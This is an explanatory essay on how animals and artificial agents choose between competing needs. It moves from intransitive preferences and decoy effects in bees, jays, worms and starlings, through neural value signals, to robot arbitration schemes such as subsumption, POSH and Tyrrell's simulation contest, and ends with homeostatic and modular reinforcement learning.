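In *Intransitivity of preferences in honey bees* (1994), Shafir gave 15 bees choices between pairs of artificial flowers that differed in depth and in how much sugar water they held. Three bees preferred flower A to B, B to C and C to D, but D to A. The other 12 bees' choices fitted a fixed ranking, but they are not clear evidence for one because they also fitted the rival explanation that bees compare flowers one feature at a time. A bee doing this might pick the shallower flower when the difference in sugar water is small, and the fuller one when the difference is large.

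An ecologist tested a similar trade-off in Algonquin Park, Ontario, with 12 wild gray jays, which store food for the winter. The birds were offered raisins inside wire-mesh tubes, where going deeper presumably felt more dangerous. The options were one raisin 28 centimeters into the tube, two at 42 centimeters, and three at 56, and each jay made 50 choices between each pair of options. On average, the jays chose one raisin over two 71% of the time and two over three 82% of the time, but one over three only 48% of the time.

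Random mistakes alone can't easily explain this. If each option had a fixed value and the birds sometimes erred, the widest gap in value should have produced the clearest preference, so the birds should have chosen the single raisin over three raisins at least 82% of the time. But the jays didn't show a reliable circular preference either. Three of the 12 birds leaned toward three raisins over one, and none of these preferences remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of birds tested. A simple rule of taking the safer food unless the other tube holds a lot more would produce the whole pattern.

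*Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* reports circular preferences in roundworms. The worms preferred the smell of trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, and isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, but diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. A group can show such a circle even when every member's preferences are consistent. If a third of the worms rank three smells ABC, a third BCA and a third CAB, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The experimenters found that such differences between individuals didn't explain the result. However, they had searched many combinations for likely circles and then adjusted the doses to get a robust one, so the experiment shows that circular preferences are possible but not that they are common.

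The researchers traced the worms' inconsistency to single sensory neurons, in which one smell changes the response to another. *Bounded rationality in C. elegans is explained by circuit-specific normalization* offers a related explanation, in which a sensory circuit scales its response to each smell according to the others present. On either account, the strength of an option depends on what it is paired with, as circular preferences require, and this happens before any drives compete. The same species chose consistently between bacterial foods, so one can't label an animal rational or irrational from a single task.

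Many animals have passed tests of transitivity, although some of these tests are easy to pass. Three options make three pairs, which allow eight possible patterns of choice, and only two of those are intransitive. An animal choosing at random will therefore look transitive 75% of the time. In *Female mate choice in convict cichlids is transitive*, 36 of 40 female fish chose transitively among three males, compared with the 30 expected by chance. The evidence from fruit flies is stronger. Males in *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive* ranked females from ten inbred strains in a consistent order, and their choices tended to increase their number of offspring.

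*Principles of Economic Rationality in Mice* also found no violations of transitivity. The rewards differed only in volume in one experiment and only in probability in the other, so the mice had no second feature to switch to. Comparing options feature by feature can produce circular preferences when animals must weigh one feature against another, as the bees and jays had to weigh food against depth.

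### Unwanted options and the effect of hunger

Experimenters have also tested whether adding a poor option changes the choice between two better ones. If each option has a fixed value, adding one that the animal ranks last shouldn't affect how it compares the other two. But Bateson, Healy and Hurly (2002) noted that the few earlier tests of rationality in animals had all found irrational behavior. In one of them, a third flower shifted the preferences of rufous hummingbirds. *Context-dependent violations of rational choice in honeybees (Apis mellifera) and gray jays* (2002) reports similar effects in two more species.

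Other results are mixed. In *Context-dependent foraging choices in risk-sensitive starlings* (2002), Bateson found that starlings' relative preferences shifted when a third option was present. The shifts were not large enough to violate transitivity overall, or the weaker rule that adding an option should never make an existing one more popular. Frog-eating bats ignored a decoy call, while fruit-eating bats changed their preferences among fruits when the options changed. Hummingbirds' preferences for nectar volume and concentration depend on the other flowers available, but their preference for flower length doesn't.

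Schuck-Paim and colleagues suspected that hunger caused many of these effects. An experimenter can tell a person what the options are, but an animal has to learn about them by trying them. If one set of options provides more food, the animal will be less hungry when it chooses. Choices that change with hunger are no more inconsistent than those of the mouse that drinks, eats and then drinks again.

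In one test, starlings chose between 5 units of food after 10 seconds and 2 units after 4 seconds, both of which give 0.5 units per second of delay. Two inferior options served as decoys, either 5 units after 20 seconds or 1 unit after 4 seconds. Both decoys give 0.25 units per second of delay, so earlier researchers might have treated them as equally nourishing. But each trial also included a 60-second pause. Over a full cycle, the first decoy provided 5/80 = 0.063 units per second and the second only 1/64 = 0.016, so a bird trained with the first decoy ate considerably more.

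The experimenters first removed the decoys and used extra food to imitate their effect on intake. The starlings preferred the larger reward more strongly when they had eaten less. With the decoys present, six birds whose intake was left to vary showed a difference in the same direction, but it was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). In another six birds, the experimenters equalized intake with extra food, and the difference disappeared.

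Each group had only six birds, so the lack of an effect in the second group is weak evidence on its own, but the three results together support the hunger explanation. They also cast doubt on earlier experiments that didn't control what the animals ate. The explanation fits the gray jays less well, because they carried the raisins away to store them.

### When circular choices bring in more food

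An animal can have good reason to choose in a circle, taking A over B, B over C and C over A, even if its hunger never changes. John McNamara, Peter Trimmer and Alasdair Houston showed this in 2014 with a mathematical model of an animal that maximizes its long-term rate of energy gain. According to the University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection*, the model assumes that the options available now are a clue to which options will be available soon, and that at least one food takes a different amount of time to handle than the others. For some combinations of foods, the animal's best policy is intransitive.

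In a simplified, made-up example, a bird has ten minutes to feed and can reach only two of the following three foods.

| Food | Energy | Minutes to eat | Minutes until it disappears if left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moth | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Grub | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Beetle | 9 | 6 | 3 |

With a moth and a grub in reach, the bird should start with the moth. Eating it takes four minutes, and the grub is still there afterward, so the bird gets 6 + 4 = 10 units. If it started with the grub, it would get only 4, because the moth would be gone. With a grub and a beetle, it should start with the grub, because it can then eat the beetle as well, for 4 + 9 = 13 units instead of 9. With a moth and a beetle, it can eat only one before the other is gone, so it should take the beetle for 9 units rather than the moth for 6. An observer who recorded only the first food taken would conclude that the bird prefers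 moths to grubs, grubs to beetles, and beetles to moths.

The bird has nonetheless maximized its energy intake every time. In Nature News' *Why 'irrational' choices can be rational* (2014), the economist Herbert Gintis points out that such choices seem to violate transitivity only because there are really more than three options. The bird is choosing between whole meals, which it ranks consistently: grub and beetle (13), moth and grub (10), beetle alone (9), moth alone (6), grub alone (4). A money pump would work on this bird only if its preferences among the meals were circular.

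In 1997, Houston had described another way for context to affect an animal's choices, which requires mistakes but no disappearing food. In his model, the probability of choosing the first of two options is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(H₁ − H₂))),

where H₁ and H₂ are the payoffs of the options. The higher β is, the more reliably the animal picks the better one. If it meets the same pair repeatedly, the time it spends on one item delays all the later ones. The cost of that delay depends on how well it will choose in future, mistakes included, so the value of an item differs from one pair to another.

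The ecologist who tested the jays ran this model with three options similar to those the birds had faced. With β below 0.7, preference was no longer strongest between the two options whose payoffs differed most, and with β below 0.1, choices violated even the weakest form of transitivity. He claimed only that a model of this kind can produce a pattern similar to the jays', not that their choices were adaptive.

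*Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates* reports that monkeys chose more consistently among foods when hungry, and that one monkey made several circular choices when full. This fits the idea that mistakes are more common when they matter less. However, she saw most pairs of foods only twice, so a couple of careless picks could have created a circle.

These models show that circular choices are compatible with maximizing energy or fitness, but not that any particular animal maximizes either. Showing that would require evidence about what the animal expects. The ecologist Tanya Latty, who has seen slime molds change their food preferences when other options are present, suggests training animals on foods that disappear and reappear with different probabilities. If the theory is right, changing those probabilities should change the animals' choices in predictable ways.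 She also notes that animals in the wild rarely have all their options at once and more often must decide whether to eat what they have found or keep looking.

### The search for a common currency in the brain

Behavior alone can't show whether an animal's brain contains a value scale, so neuroscientists have looked for one directly. Their main candidate is the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes. In 2006, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad recorded from neurons there while monkeys chose between varying amounts of different juices. The choices showed how much of one juice a monkey would accept in place of another. Some of the neurons tracked the value of the juice the monkey chose, whichever juice it was, as expected if they represented value on a common scale.

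*Neural Representation of Costs and Rewards in Decision Making* (Chen, 2021) reviews evidence of value-related activity in other regions too. One of them, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, responds to the value of a reward whether or not the animal has to move to get it. Many researchers believe this region combines different values into one.

Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv challenged this interpretation in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (2021), arguing that the brain may not use a common scale of value to make choices. Brain activity that rises with value need not represent value, since a better reward can also attract more attention or prompt more vigorous movement. They propose instead that animals learn directly what to do in each situation. A mouse could learn to turn left when it hears a tone because turning left has worked before, without storing an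 estimate of the left side's value. Animals could make other choices using simple rules, such as comparing options one feature at a time, and the honeybee results fit such a rule.

Chen also concludes that the brain doesn't store an option's total value as a single number. In this view, several regions compare different features at the same time, and a choice emerges from local competition between networks of neurons. Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, for example, respond to a reward's taste, smell, appearance and texture as well as its value.

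Dopamine is not a simple value signal. Chen describes recordings in mice in which some dopamine neurons responded positively to almost any reward and others only to very large ones, so that together they represented a range of possible outcomes. Before these recordings, researchers had long thought that the neurons' firing encoded a single number, the difference between the reward an animal expected and the reward it got. In another experiment, dopamine release increased when an animal had to move to get a reward but not when it had to keep still, which suggests that dopamine has more to do with the motivation to act than with the reward's value.

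Stimulation experiments provide the best evidence for utility maximization. In 2020, Padoa-Schioppa and colleagues passed electric current into the orbitofrontal cortex of monkeys that were choosing between juices. A weak current raised the value the monkeys placed on individual offers and so biased their choices in a predictable direction, while a strong current made the choices more variable. Activity there is therefore unlikely to be just a by-product of choices made elsewhere. However, the neurons could represent particular juices and how good each one is without placing everything an animal might want on a single scale.

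A choice between two juices also involves only one or two closely related drives. A common currency for all drives would have to compare juice with danger. Chen reports that in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex of monkeys, neurons toward the bottom respond mainly to attractive things and neurons toward the top mainly to unpleasant ones. Both kinds of signals converge in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum whose activity also depends on internal states such as hunger. Hunger and fear might be converted to a common scale there, or they might simply inhibit each other, as the centers do in Tinbergen's hierarchy.

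## How behavior-based robots arbitrate between goals

We can read a robot's program to see whether it puts hunger and fear on a common scale, which we can't do with a monkey. Since the 1980s, roboticists have tried several ways of settling conflicts between a robot's goals, some with such a scale and some without. Many were reacting against robots that made a complete plan before acting, because such a plan can fail as soon as something unexpected gets in the way. *Behavior-based* robots instead run many small programs, called behaviors, at the same time. One might steer around obstacles while another steers toward a goal, so the designer has to decide how they share control of the wheels.

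### Layers that override each other

The roboticist Rodney Brooks resolved conflicts between goals by wiring control layers together in his *subsumption architecture*, introduced in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (1986). The lowest layer keeps the robot from hitting things, the next makes it wander, and the one above that makes it explore. Further layers would build maps, detect changes and make plans. All the layers run at once, but a higher layer can *suppress* a lower one by replacing the lower layer's output with its own. The lower layer keeps running and regains control when the suppression ends.

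The University of Auckland's *Subsumption architecture*, a set of course notes, gives an invented example of a robot that clears rubbish from a floor. Wandering is level 1, backing away when the front bumper touches something is level 2, and taking a piece of rubbish to the basket is level 7. Higher levels suppress lower ones. The robot backs away if it hits a wall while wandering, but if it hits the wall while carrying rubbish, it keeps pushing against it because level 7 suppresses level 2. The designer can add an exception for this case, but only after thinking of the conflict.

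The designer of this robot has already decided which signal overrides which, so the robot has no common currency for measuring how much it matters to reach the basket or to get away from the wall. Tyrrell left subsumption out of his comparison of mechanisms because he considered it a way of building arbitration rules, not a rule itself. A designer could use it to build almost any of the other mechanisms.

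### Spreading activation

Pattie Maes's network, which she published in 1989, has no fixed priorities. It consists of nodes such as "drink" and "approach water". Each node has a list of conditions that must hold before it can run, such as having water within reach, and lists of the conditions that it tends to make true or false. It also has an *activation*, a number for how appropriate it is at the moment. The network selects an action in three steps:

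1. Sensors add activation to nodes whose conditions hold, and drives add activation to nodes that would satisfy them.
2. Nodes pass activation to each other. A node that can't run yet sends some to any node that could supply a missing condition, and a node that can run sends some to the nodes it would enable. Nodes also inhibit others that would undo their own conditions.
3. Among the nodes that can run and have an activation above a threshold, the one with the highest activation runs. If there are none, the threshold drops by 10% and the process repeats.

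Suppose a thirsty mouse sees a puddle across the yard. Thirst activates "drink", which can't run because the water is out of reach. "Drink" therefore sends activation to "approach water", which can run, and the mouse sets off. When it arrives, "drink" can run.

Activation is a common measure to which thirst, fear and the sight of a puddle all contribute. After one or more rounds of spreading activation, the network selects an action directly, without first selecting a drive.

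### Preferences and votes

The roboticists Julio Rosenblatt and David Payton also postponed the choice until the level of actions, but they kept a hierarchy. In their 1989 design, which Tyrrell calls a *free-flow hierarchy*, every node stays active and passes positive or negative preferences to the nodes below it. Only the actions at the bottom compete, and the one with the highest activation wins. In a strict hierarchy like Tinbergen's, by contrast, the winner at each level shuts out its rivals.

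Tyrrell compares strict and free-flow hierarchies to two ways a prime minister could choose a policy with the cabinet. In a strict hierarchy, the prime minister decides which department has the most pressing problem and adopts the policy that suits that department best. In a free-flow hierarchy, each minister rates every policy, and the prime minister picks the one with the best ratings overall. In another of his examples, an animal has a hazard to its north and food to its west. If avoiding the hazard wins in a strict hierarchy, the animal heads south, directly away from the hazard. In a free-flow hierarchy, the hazard counts against going north and the food counts for going west, so the animal goes west.

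Rosenblatt later dropped the hierarchy in DAMN, the Distributed Architecture for Mobile Navigation, which he developed at Carnegie Mellon University. A central arbiter lists the moves that the robot could make next. Each behavior votes by giving every move a score, and the arbiter adds up the scores after multiplying each behavior's votes by a weight. Here is a made-up example of a robot with an obstacle between it and its goal:

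| Move | Reach goal | Avoid obstacle | Total with equal weights | Total with double weight on obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| Slight left | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Hard left | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 |

The robot turns slightly left as a compromise when the weights are equal, and hard left when obstacle avoidance is weighted double. A separate part of the program can change the weights as circumstances change.

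The free-flow hierarchy and DAMN both score actions in a common currency and choose only at the end. If the scores reflect what will probably happen, an arbiter that picks the action with the highest total comes close to maximizing expected utility.

### Plans with fixed priorities

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson went back to fixed priorities. *Hierarchy and Sequence vs. Full Parallelism in Action Selection* (2000) describes her method, POSH (for "parallel-rooted, ordered, slip-stack hierarchical"). A POSH program has a top-level list of drives in order of priority, each with a trigger. The program goes down the list to the first drive whose trigger is true, performs one small step of that drive's plan, and starts again from the top. An animal can therefore stop mating within one step if a predator appears.

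Each drive's plan can itself be a list of actions in order of priority. Under the mating plan, for example, the animal copulates if a female it has courted is here, otherwise courts if any receptive female is here, and otherwise approaches one. The program is written without assuming that any step has worked, so if courting fails, the animal tries again or does something else on the next pass.

Under such a rule, a drive near the top could keep every drive below it from acting. Bryson therefore made some drives pause after acting. Her simulated animal's drive to look around for predators, for instance, pauses for at least five cycles after each look.

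POSH ranks drives in a fixed order of priority instead of comparing them in a common currency. Thresholds turn perceptions into yes-or-no answers, such as whether the animal is sure enough that it sees a predator, and the program uses these answers and the ranking to choose a drive. It chooses an action only after choosing a drive, as in Hull's theory, though Hull's drives varied in strength.

### A contest in a simulated world

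Tyrrell tested his mechanisms in a simulation because the robots of the time could do little except drive around. His simulated animal had to get water and three kinds of nutrients, keep clean, stay at a safe temperature, and return to its den at night. Cliffs, wandering herds and two kinds of predators could harm it, and its senses were so poor that it often perceived predators that weren't there. He scored each mechanism by how many times the animal mated before it died.

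He spent about the same amount of time tuning each mechanism by hand, then ran it for about 1,650 lives in the standard world, each with a new random layout. He repeated the test in three variants of the world, which changed how the animal perceived, navigated or moved. The mean numbers of matings were:

| Mechanism | Standard | Perception changed | Navigation changed | Movement changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
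| Extended Rosenblatt and Payton | 8.09 | 3.61 | 8.16 | 13.38 |
| Strict hierarchy | 6.69 | 3.48 | 6.48 | 7.79 |
| Simple drives | 6.44 | 3.29 | 6.41 | 8.78 |
| Lorenz | 2.39 | 1.40 | 2.48 | 4.58 |
| Maes | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.43 |

Luck played a large part in any single life. In the standard world, the winner's standard deviation was 7.06, nearly as large as its mean. With so many runs, its lead over the strict hierarchy was still too large to be chance. The strict hierarchy's small lead over simple drives could be chance, and simple drives did slightly better when Tyrrell averaged all four worlds. In the world with changed perception, even the winner's lead over the strict hierarchy was only about one standard error.

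The winner was Tyrrell's extension of Rosenblatt and Payton's network. In his first version, which added up preferences, the animal kept walking, rarely ate, drank or mated, and scored zero. Suppose the animal has food at its feet, sees more food to the west, and remembers food there. Eating gets a preference of 0.9. Walking west gets 0.4 for the food it sees, 0.4 for the food it remembers and 0.4 for exploring. These add up to 1.2, so the animal walks west, even though all three preferences come from the same hunger, which one meal could satisfy.

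Tyrrell replaced the sum with a rule partway between adding up all the preferences and counting only the largest. He also added penalties for actions whose benefits are delayed or uncertain, so that eating food now usually beats approaching food that the animal only remembers. He wanted each action's activation to reflect how much the action would add to the animal's expected reproductive success, which he also calls utility. The mechanism that performed best was therefore the closest in design to an expected utility maximizer, although its weights were set by hand and it didn't predict the outcomes of its actions.

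Comparing the winner with the strict hierarchy is the best way to measure the benefit of combining preferences. Tyrrell gave the strict hierarchy the same lower-level connections and penalties as the winner, but it passed along only the strongest preference at each point. The winner mated 21% more often in the standard world. The comparison isn't perfect because the strict hierarchy calculated the strength of its top-level needs with formulas from the simple drive model.

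### Why the other mechanisms fell short

Simple drives did respectably once Tyrrell had found a good way to combine needs with opportunities. In his final version, the strength of thirst was

0.95 × (deficit + deficit × water stimulus),

where the deficit is how short of water the animal is, and the stimulus is how strongly it perceives or remembers a source of water. With a deficit of 0.5, thirst is 0.475 if the animal knows of no water and 0.95 if the stimulus is at its maximum of 1. Simple addition would draw even an animal that wasn't thirsty to water, and simple multiplication would keep an animal dying of thirst from searching when it knew of no water. The main remaining weakness was that the animal could not choose compromise actions.

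Lorenz's reservoirs did worse because their level depends on how long a need has lasted as well as how great it is. In the first version, when an animal hadn't mated for a long time, its urge to reproduce grew so strong that it outweighed even the need to escape predators. Tyrrell limited how full the reservoirs could get and froze them overnight. Their levels still drifted away from the animal's actual needs, partly because food and water became easier to find as it learned where they were. Tyrrell also argues that, in principle, how long an animal has been hungry shouldn't affect its choice, except where the past helps it act more efficiently in the future. But he found the Lorenz animal's behavior unusually single-minded and well coordinated.

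One of two flaws in Maes's network that Tyrrell could not fix without redesigning it was that hunger reached "approach food" only through the nodes for eating. The animal could eat cereal, fruit or prey, so when none of these was within reach, all three nodes sent activation to "approach food" and the same hunger was counted three times. Dividing the activation by the number of senders would fix this, but it would unfairly weaken "explore", which received activation on behalf of hunger, thirst and mating. The network did not record which drive the activation came from, so no single rule worked for both nodes.

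The other flaw is a feedback loop. Suppose the animal is equally hungry and thirsty, with food at its feet and water some distance away. "Drink" can't run, so it sends activation to "approach water", which can run and therefore sends activation back. The activation of both keeps growing. "Eat" can already run and isn't part of such a loop. Tyrrell calculated that, in a simplified case, "approach water" overtakes "eat" after at most five rounds. The animal then walks away from food it could have eaten immediately.

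Tyrrell considers these diagnoses firmer evidence than the exact scores, and his comparison was not entirely even. Rosenblatt and Payton's network at first scored lower than Maes's, and he invented new rules to improve it. He also made repairs to Maes's network, but stopped when the next one would have altered its basic design. Maes had reported that her network worked well on planning problems, which have fewer competing goals.

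### Bryson's rematch

Tyrrell concluded that an agent should not discard any drive's preferences before the final choice. Bryson suspected that this makes an agent too hard to design, and tested POSH in Tyrrell's simulation against Tyrrell's own code for the winning network.

Bryson's first animal only pursued mates. On average, it lived for less than half a day but mated slightly more than twice, which already beat Maes's network. She then added drives for fleeing, going home, looking around, feeding and sleeping, and watched the animal to see what went wrong. Cats often killed it while it was holding still to avoid detection, so she stopped it from freezing when a cat was near. It sometimes wandered too far to find its den, so she added a rule that sent it toward home when it was getting lost. Finally, she tried random values for six thresholds in 4,400 runs and retested the most successful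 combinations. The best one raised the score by 25%.

She also compared the two agents in versions of the worlds where food was much scarcer:

| World | POSH | Tyrrell's network | POSH, scarce food | Tyrrell's network, scarce food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.12 | 8.09 | 8.17 | 4.77 |
| Perception changed | 4.02 | 3.61 | 3.56 | 2.46 |
| Navigation changed | 9.67 | 8.16 | 10.79 | 4.56 |
| Movement changed | 11.23 | 13.38 | 10.74 | 12.53 |

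With normal amounts of food, POSH scored higher than Tyrrell's network in three worlds and lower in the fourth, and its overall lead was not statistically significant. When food was scarce in the standard world, POSH's score fell by 10% and the network's by 41%. The gap may be due to Tyrrell having tuned his weights in a world with plenty of food, so it doesn't show that combining preferences works badly when food is scarce.

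Bryson's animal did not make the best use of its time either. In the world with changed navigation, it mated more often when food was scarce, so it was probably spending too much time on food when food was plentiful. She suspected the same problem in the world where it lost. Running and mating used much less energy there, so an animal could eat less and pursue mates more.

POSH was far simpler than Tyrrell's network. It had 26 thresholds, all but six set to one of four standard values, while the network had 264 weights. Bryson argues that finding a good design is the main difficulty in building an intelligent agent, whether the designer is a person or evolution, and that an agent is easier to design well if it ignores some information. Her results support this, but they don't separate the effect of the arbitration rule from the effect of tuning. Tyrrell set his weights by hand after trying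 and failing to set them with genetic algorithms, while Bryson used a random search to set her most important thresholds. A similar search might have improved his network too, although 264 weights are much harder to search than six thresholds.

Bryson's animal copes with many needs in a dangerous world without converting them to a common currency. However, its thresholds contain trade-offs that a utility maximizer would make explicitly. If the animal reacts to every faint sign of a predator, it keeps breaking off from mating, and if it ignores too many signs, it dies young. Bryson weighed these risks for the animal when she kept the thresholds that produced the most matings. In Spurrett's terms, the scale on which safety and mating were compared is ultimate, not proximal.

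### How much compromise actions help

Bryson's results also cast doubt on the value of compromise actions. She counted only one case of compromise in her agent, in how it looked for food and other resources, and removed it while trying to improve the agent's performance in the world with changed movement. But the agent still made some compromises when it moved. It had been running into cliffs and other animals while pursuing mates, so she made the routine that picks its direction account for these dangers. Its top-level drives took turns, but one drive could still affect how the agent carried out another's plan.

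Frederick Crabbe studied this kind of compromise separately in a paper in *Modeling Natural Action Selection* (Bryson, Prescott and Seth, 2005). An agent wants to reach a target, such as a mate, near a danger, such as a predator. At each step the target may disappear, the danger may leave, and the danger may strike if the agent is close enough. Reaching the target is worth 100 and being struck costs 100. If only the target remains, the agent's expected utility is

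100 × *pᵈ*,

where *p* is the probability that the target stays for another step and *d* is the distance to it in steps. With *p* = 0.995, a target 40 steps away is worth about 82, and one 80 steps away is worth about 67. Long detours are therefore costly.

Crabbe calculated the best possible move from each point on a grid and compared the results with simpler rules. Under one rule, winner-take-all, the agent heads for the target until it enters the danger zone, then heads directly away from the danger until it is out again. It zigzags along the edge and takes far longer to arrive. The optimal strategy did 29.6% better than this rule on average. Under another rule, the agent heads for the target but walks along the edge of the danger zone when the direct route would cross it. The optimal strategy beat this rule by only 0.1%.

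Nearly all the benefit thus comes from not zigzagging, and an agent can avoid zigzagging without weighing danger against reward. The drive to avoid danger only has to rule out some moves, and the other drive can choose among the rest. Tyrrell's animal, with a hazard to the north and food to the west, could likewise go west if the hazard only ruled out going north. A strict hierarchy fails in this case because the drive to avoid the hazard sets the animal's exact direction, even though several directions would be safe.

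The optimal strategy also compromised in unexpected places. Inside the danger zone, the agent often fled directly from the danger and ignored the target. If it started on the far side of the danger, however, it began to curve around the zone well before reaching it. This detour requires the agent to anticipate the danger, because a fear drive that responds only to nearby predators would not yet be active.

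In earlier work, Crabbe found that when an agent has two attractive targets, either of which might disappear, the best compromise path is only slightly better than the best strategy that pursues one target at a time. Some apparent compromises in animals may not help them at all. Lorenz observed that a goose's neck trembles when the goose wants grain from a person's hand but doesn't quite dare to take it. Tyrrell took this as a sign that both drives remain active, as in a free-flow hierarchy. Crabbe replies that trembling is probably one of the least useful things the goose could do, and that two behaviors may simply be using the neck at the same time.

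He suggests that compromise helps more when an agent chooses where to go than when it chooses its next step. Suppose an animal that needs food and water could walk 5 steps to food worth 10 and then 8 steps to water worth 10, or walk 4 steps to a place with poorer food and water worth 7 each. If each step subtracts 1 from the total, the separate trips yield 20 − 13 = 7 and the shared place yields 14 − 4 = 10. An animal that weighs hunger and thirst together would choose the shared place, which it would miss if it considered only one of them.

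Combining preferences helped in Tyrrell's contest but hardly mattered in Crabbe's calculations, possibly because Tyrrell's animal moved on a coarse grid, where even a single step could commit it to one place over another. Crabbe offered this explanation as a hypothesis and left testing it to future work.

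## Learning agents with a separate value function for each drive

Tyrrell set the 264 weights of his best network by hand, and Bryson improved her simulated animal by watching what killed it. A program can instead learn how much each action helps each drive through *reinforcement learning*, which is learning from numerical rewards. Humphrys (1996), in *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning*, noted that such learning already produces a number for how good each action is, so designers might not have to invent formulas for it. But because the drives share one body, the agent still needs a rule for combining their numbers, and some rules bring back the common scale that separate drives seemed to avoid.

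### How an agent learns the value of an action

At each step, the agent observes its state, takes an action, receives a reward and observes the next state. It tries to collect as much reward as possible over time, but later rewards count for less. A reward *n* steps away counts for γⁿ of its full size, where the *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1. The *Q-value* of an action in a given state is the discounted total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then behaves as well as it can. In *Q-learning*, the agent moves its estimate of this value a little after each step, toward

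reward + γ × (highest Q-value in the next state).

Suppose a mouse can get a single drink worth a reward of 1, and γ is 0.9. Drinking has a Q-value of 1, the step that brings the mouse to the puddle has 0.9, and the step before that has 0.81. The mouse learns to approach water even though only drinking gives a reward. In Maes's network, "drink" and "approach water" could keep increasing each other's activation. Q-values can't build up in a loop like this because they shrink with every step away from the drink.

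### Turning needs into rewards

Most reinforcement learning takes the reward as given. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derive it from the body's needs. They first measure how far the whole body is from its set points:

D = (|h₁\* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂\* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m),

where h₁ is the current level of one internal variable, such as body water, h₁\* is its set point, and *n* and *m* are constants. The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces this distance:

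reward = D(before) − D(after).

With *n* = 4 and *m* = 2, an animal that is 3 units short of food and needs nothing else has D = √81 = 9. A meal of one unit lowers D to √16 = 4, for a reward of 5. If the animal were only 2 units short, the same meal would give a reward of 4 − 1 = 3, so food is more rewarding to a hungrier animal. If the animal is 3 units short of both food and water, the meal lowers D from √162 to √97, or from about 12.7 to 9.8. The reward is only about 2.9, so thirst makes food less rewarding. Keramati and Gutkin cite similar effects in real animals: hunger inhibits sexual behavior, and a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus.

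The formula also makes the animal cautious. An animal 3 units short of food gets a reward of 5 from one certain unit, but an average reward of only (8 + 0)/2 = 4 from an even chance of two units or nothing.

Keramati and Gutkin proved that an animal which maximizes its discounted reward also minimizes its discounted distance from the set points. If time runs in steps, the total discounted reward is

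D₀ − (1 − γ) × (D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …).

The animal can't change the starting distance D₀, so it maximizes its reward by minimizing the sum in brackets. This only works if γ is less than 1. Without discounting, the rewards add up to the starting distance minus the final one, so an animal that nearly died of thirst along the way would score as well as one that stayed comfortable, if both started and ended at the same distances.

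Because the total includes later steps, the agent can learn to act before a need arises. Keramati and Gutkin simulated an experiment in which animals received a daily injection of ethanol, which cools the body, after a warning cue. The animals' temperature dropped significantly on the first day, but the drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the cue came without ethanol and their temperature rose above normal, so they had learned to warm themselves in advance. The simulated agent learned to do the same, which would be impossible with a drive that responds only to a current deficit.

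An agent with this reward has separate set points for hunger and thirst but still maximizes a single number. Its drives never compete for control of the body, because the formula for D combines them before the agent chooses an action. Later versions also combine the drives. In Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues (2024), *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)*, the agent has to manage two resources and two kinds of fatigue, and its needs keep changing while it rests, but it still aims to minimize one discounted total.

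### Three rules for the same choice

The alternative is to keep the rewards apart. Each drive gets its own *module*, a part of the agent that learns Q-values from that drive's rewards alone. Suppose module 1 learns about hunger and module 2 about thirst, and the agent can go to a patch of seed (action *a*), a juicy fruit (*b*) or a puddle (*c*):

| | *a* | *b* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module 1 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
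| Module 2 | 0 | 6 | 9 |
| Sum | 10 | 12 | 9 |
| Worst loss | 9 | 4 | 10 |

An arbitration rule based on the highest single value selects *a*, because module 1 gives it a 10. A rule that adds the modules' values selects *b*, the compromise action.

A third rule picks the action whose largest loss to any module is smallest. Humphrys, in *Action selection in a hypothetical house robot*, points out that Q-values also show how much a module will lose if it doesn't get its preferred action, though most programs don't use this information. If the agent takes *a*, module 2 gets 0 instead of 9, so it loses 9. If the agent takes *c*, module 1 loses 10. If it takes *b*, module 1 loses 4 and module 2 loses 3, so this rule also picks *b*.

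Multiplying all of module 2's values by 10 gives 0, 60 and 90. Module 2 still ranks *c* above *b* and *b* above *a*, in the same proportions, so on its own it would behave as before. But the sums are now 10, 66 and 90, so the agent goes to the puddle (*c*). The other two rules also switch to *c*, which now has the highest single value (90) and the smallest worst loss (10, compared with 30 for *b* and 90 for *a*).

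Each module's values have an arbitrary zero and unit, like the traveler's scores for Cardiff, Bangkok and Amsterdam. This doesn't matter when the agent compares a module's values only with each other. To compare values across modules, someone has to decide how much hunger equals how much thirst. The sum and worst-loss rules need only a shared unit, since adding 2 to all of module 2's values changes neither rule's choice. The highest-value rule also needs a shared zero, because the same addition would make module 2's values 2, 8 and 11, and the rule would then pick *c*.

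### Letting the module with the most to lose decide

Humphrys's *W-learning* lets modules find out their losses by experience. In each state, every module suggests its best action along with a number W, and the agent performs the action with the highest W. Each losing module then moves its W for that state toward

(Q-value of the action it suggested) − (reward it got + γ × its highest Q-value in the next state).

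A module's loss is the difference between what it expected from its own action and what it got from the winner's. A large loss raises the module's strength, W, so it may win the next time the agent is in that state. The winner's W stays the same. Humphrys explains in *W-learning (Minimize the Worst Unhappiness)* that if the winner updated its own W, it would record no loss, and its W would fall until another module overtook it, so the competition would never settle.

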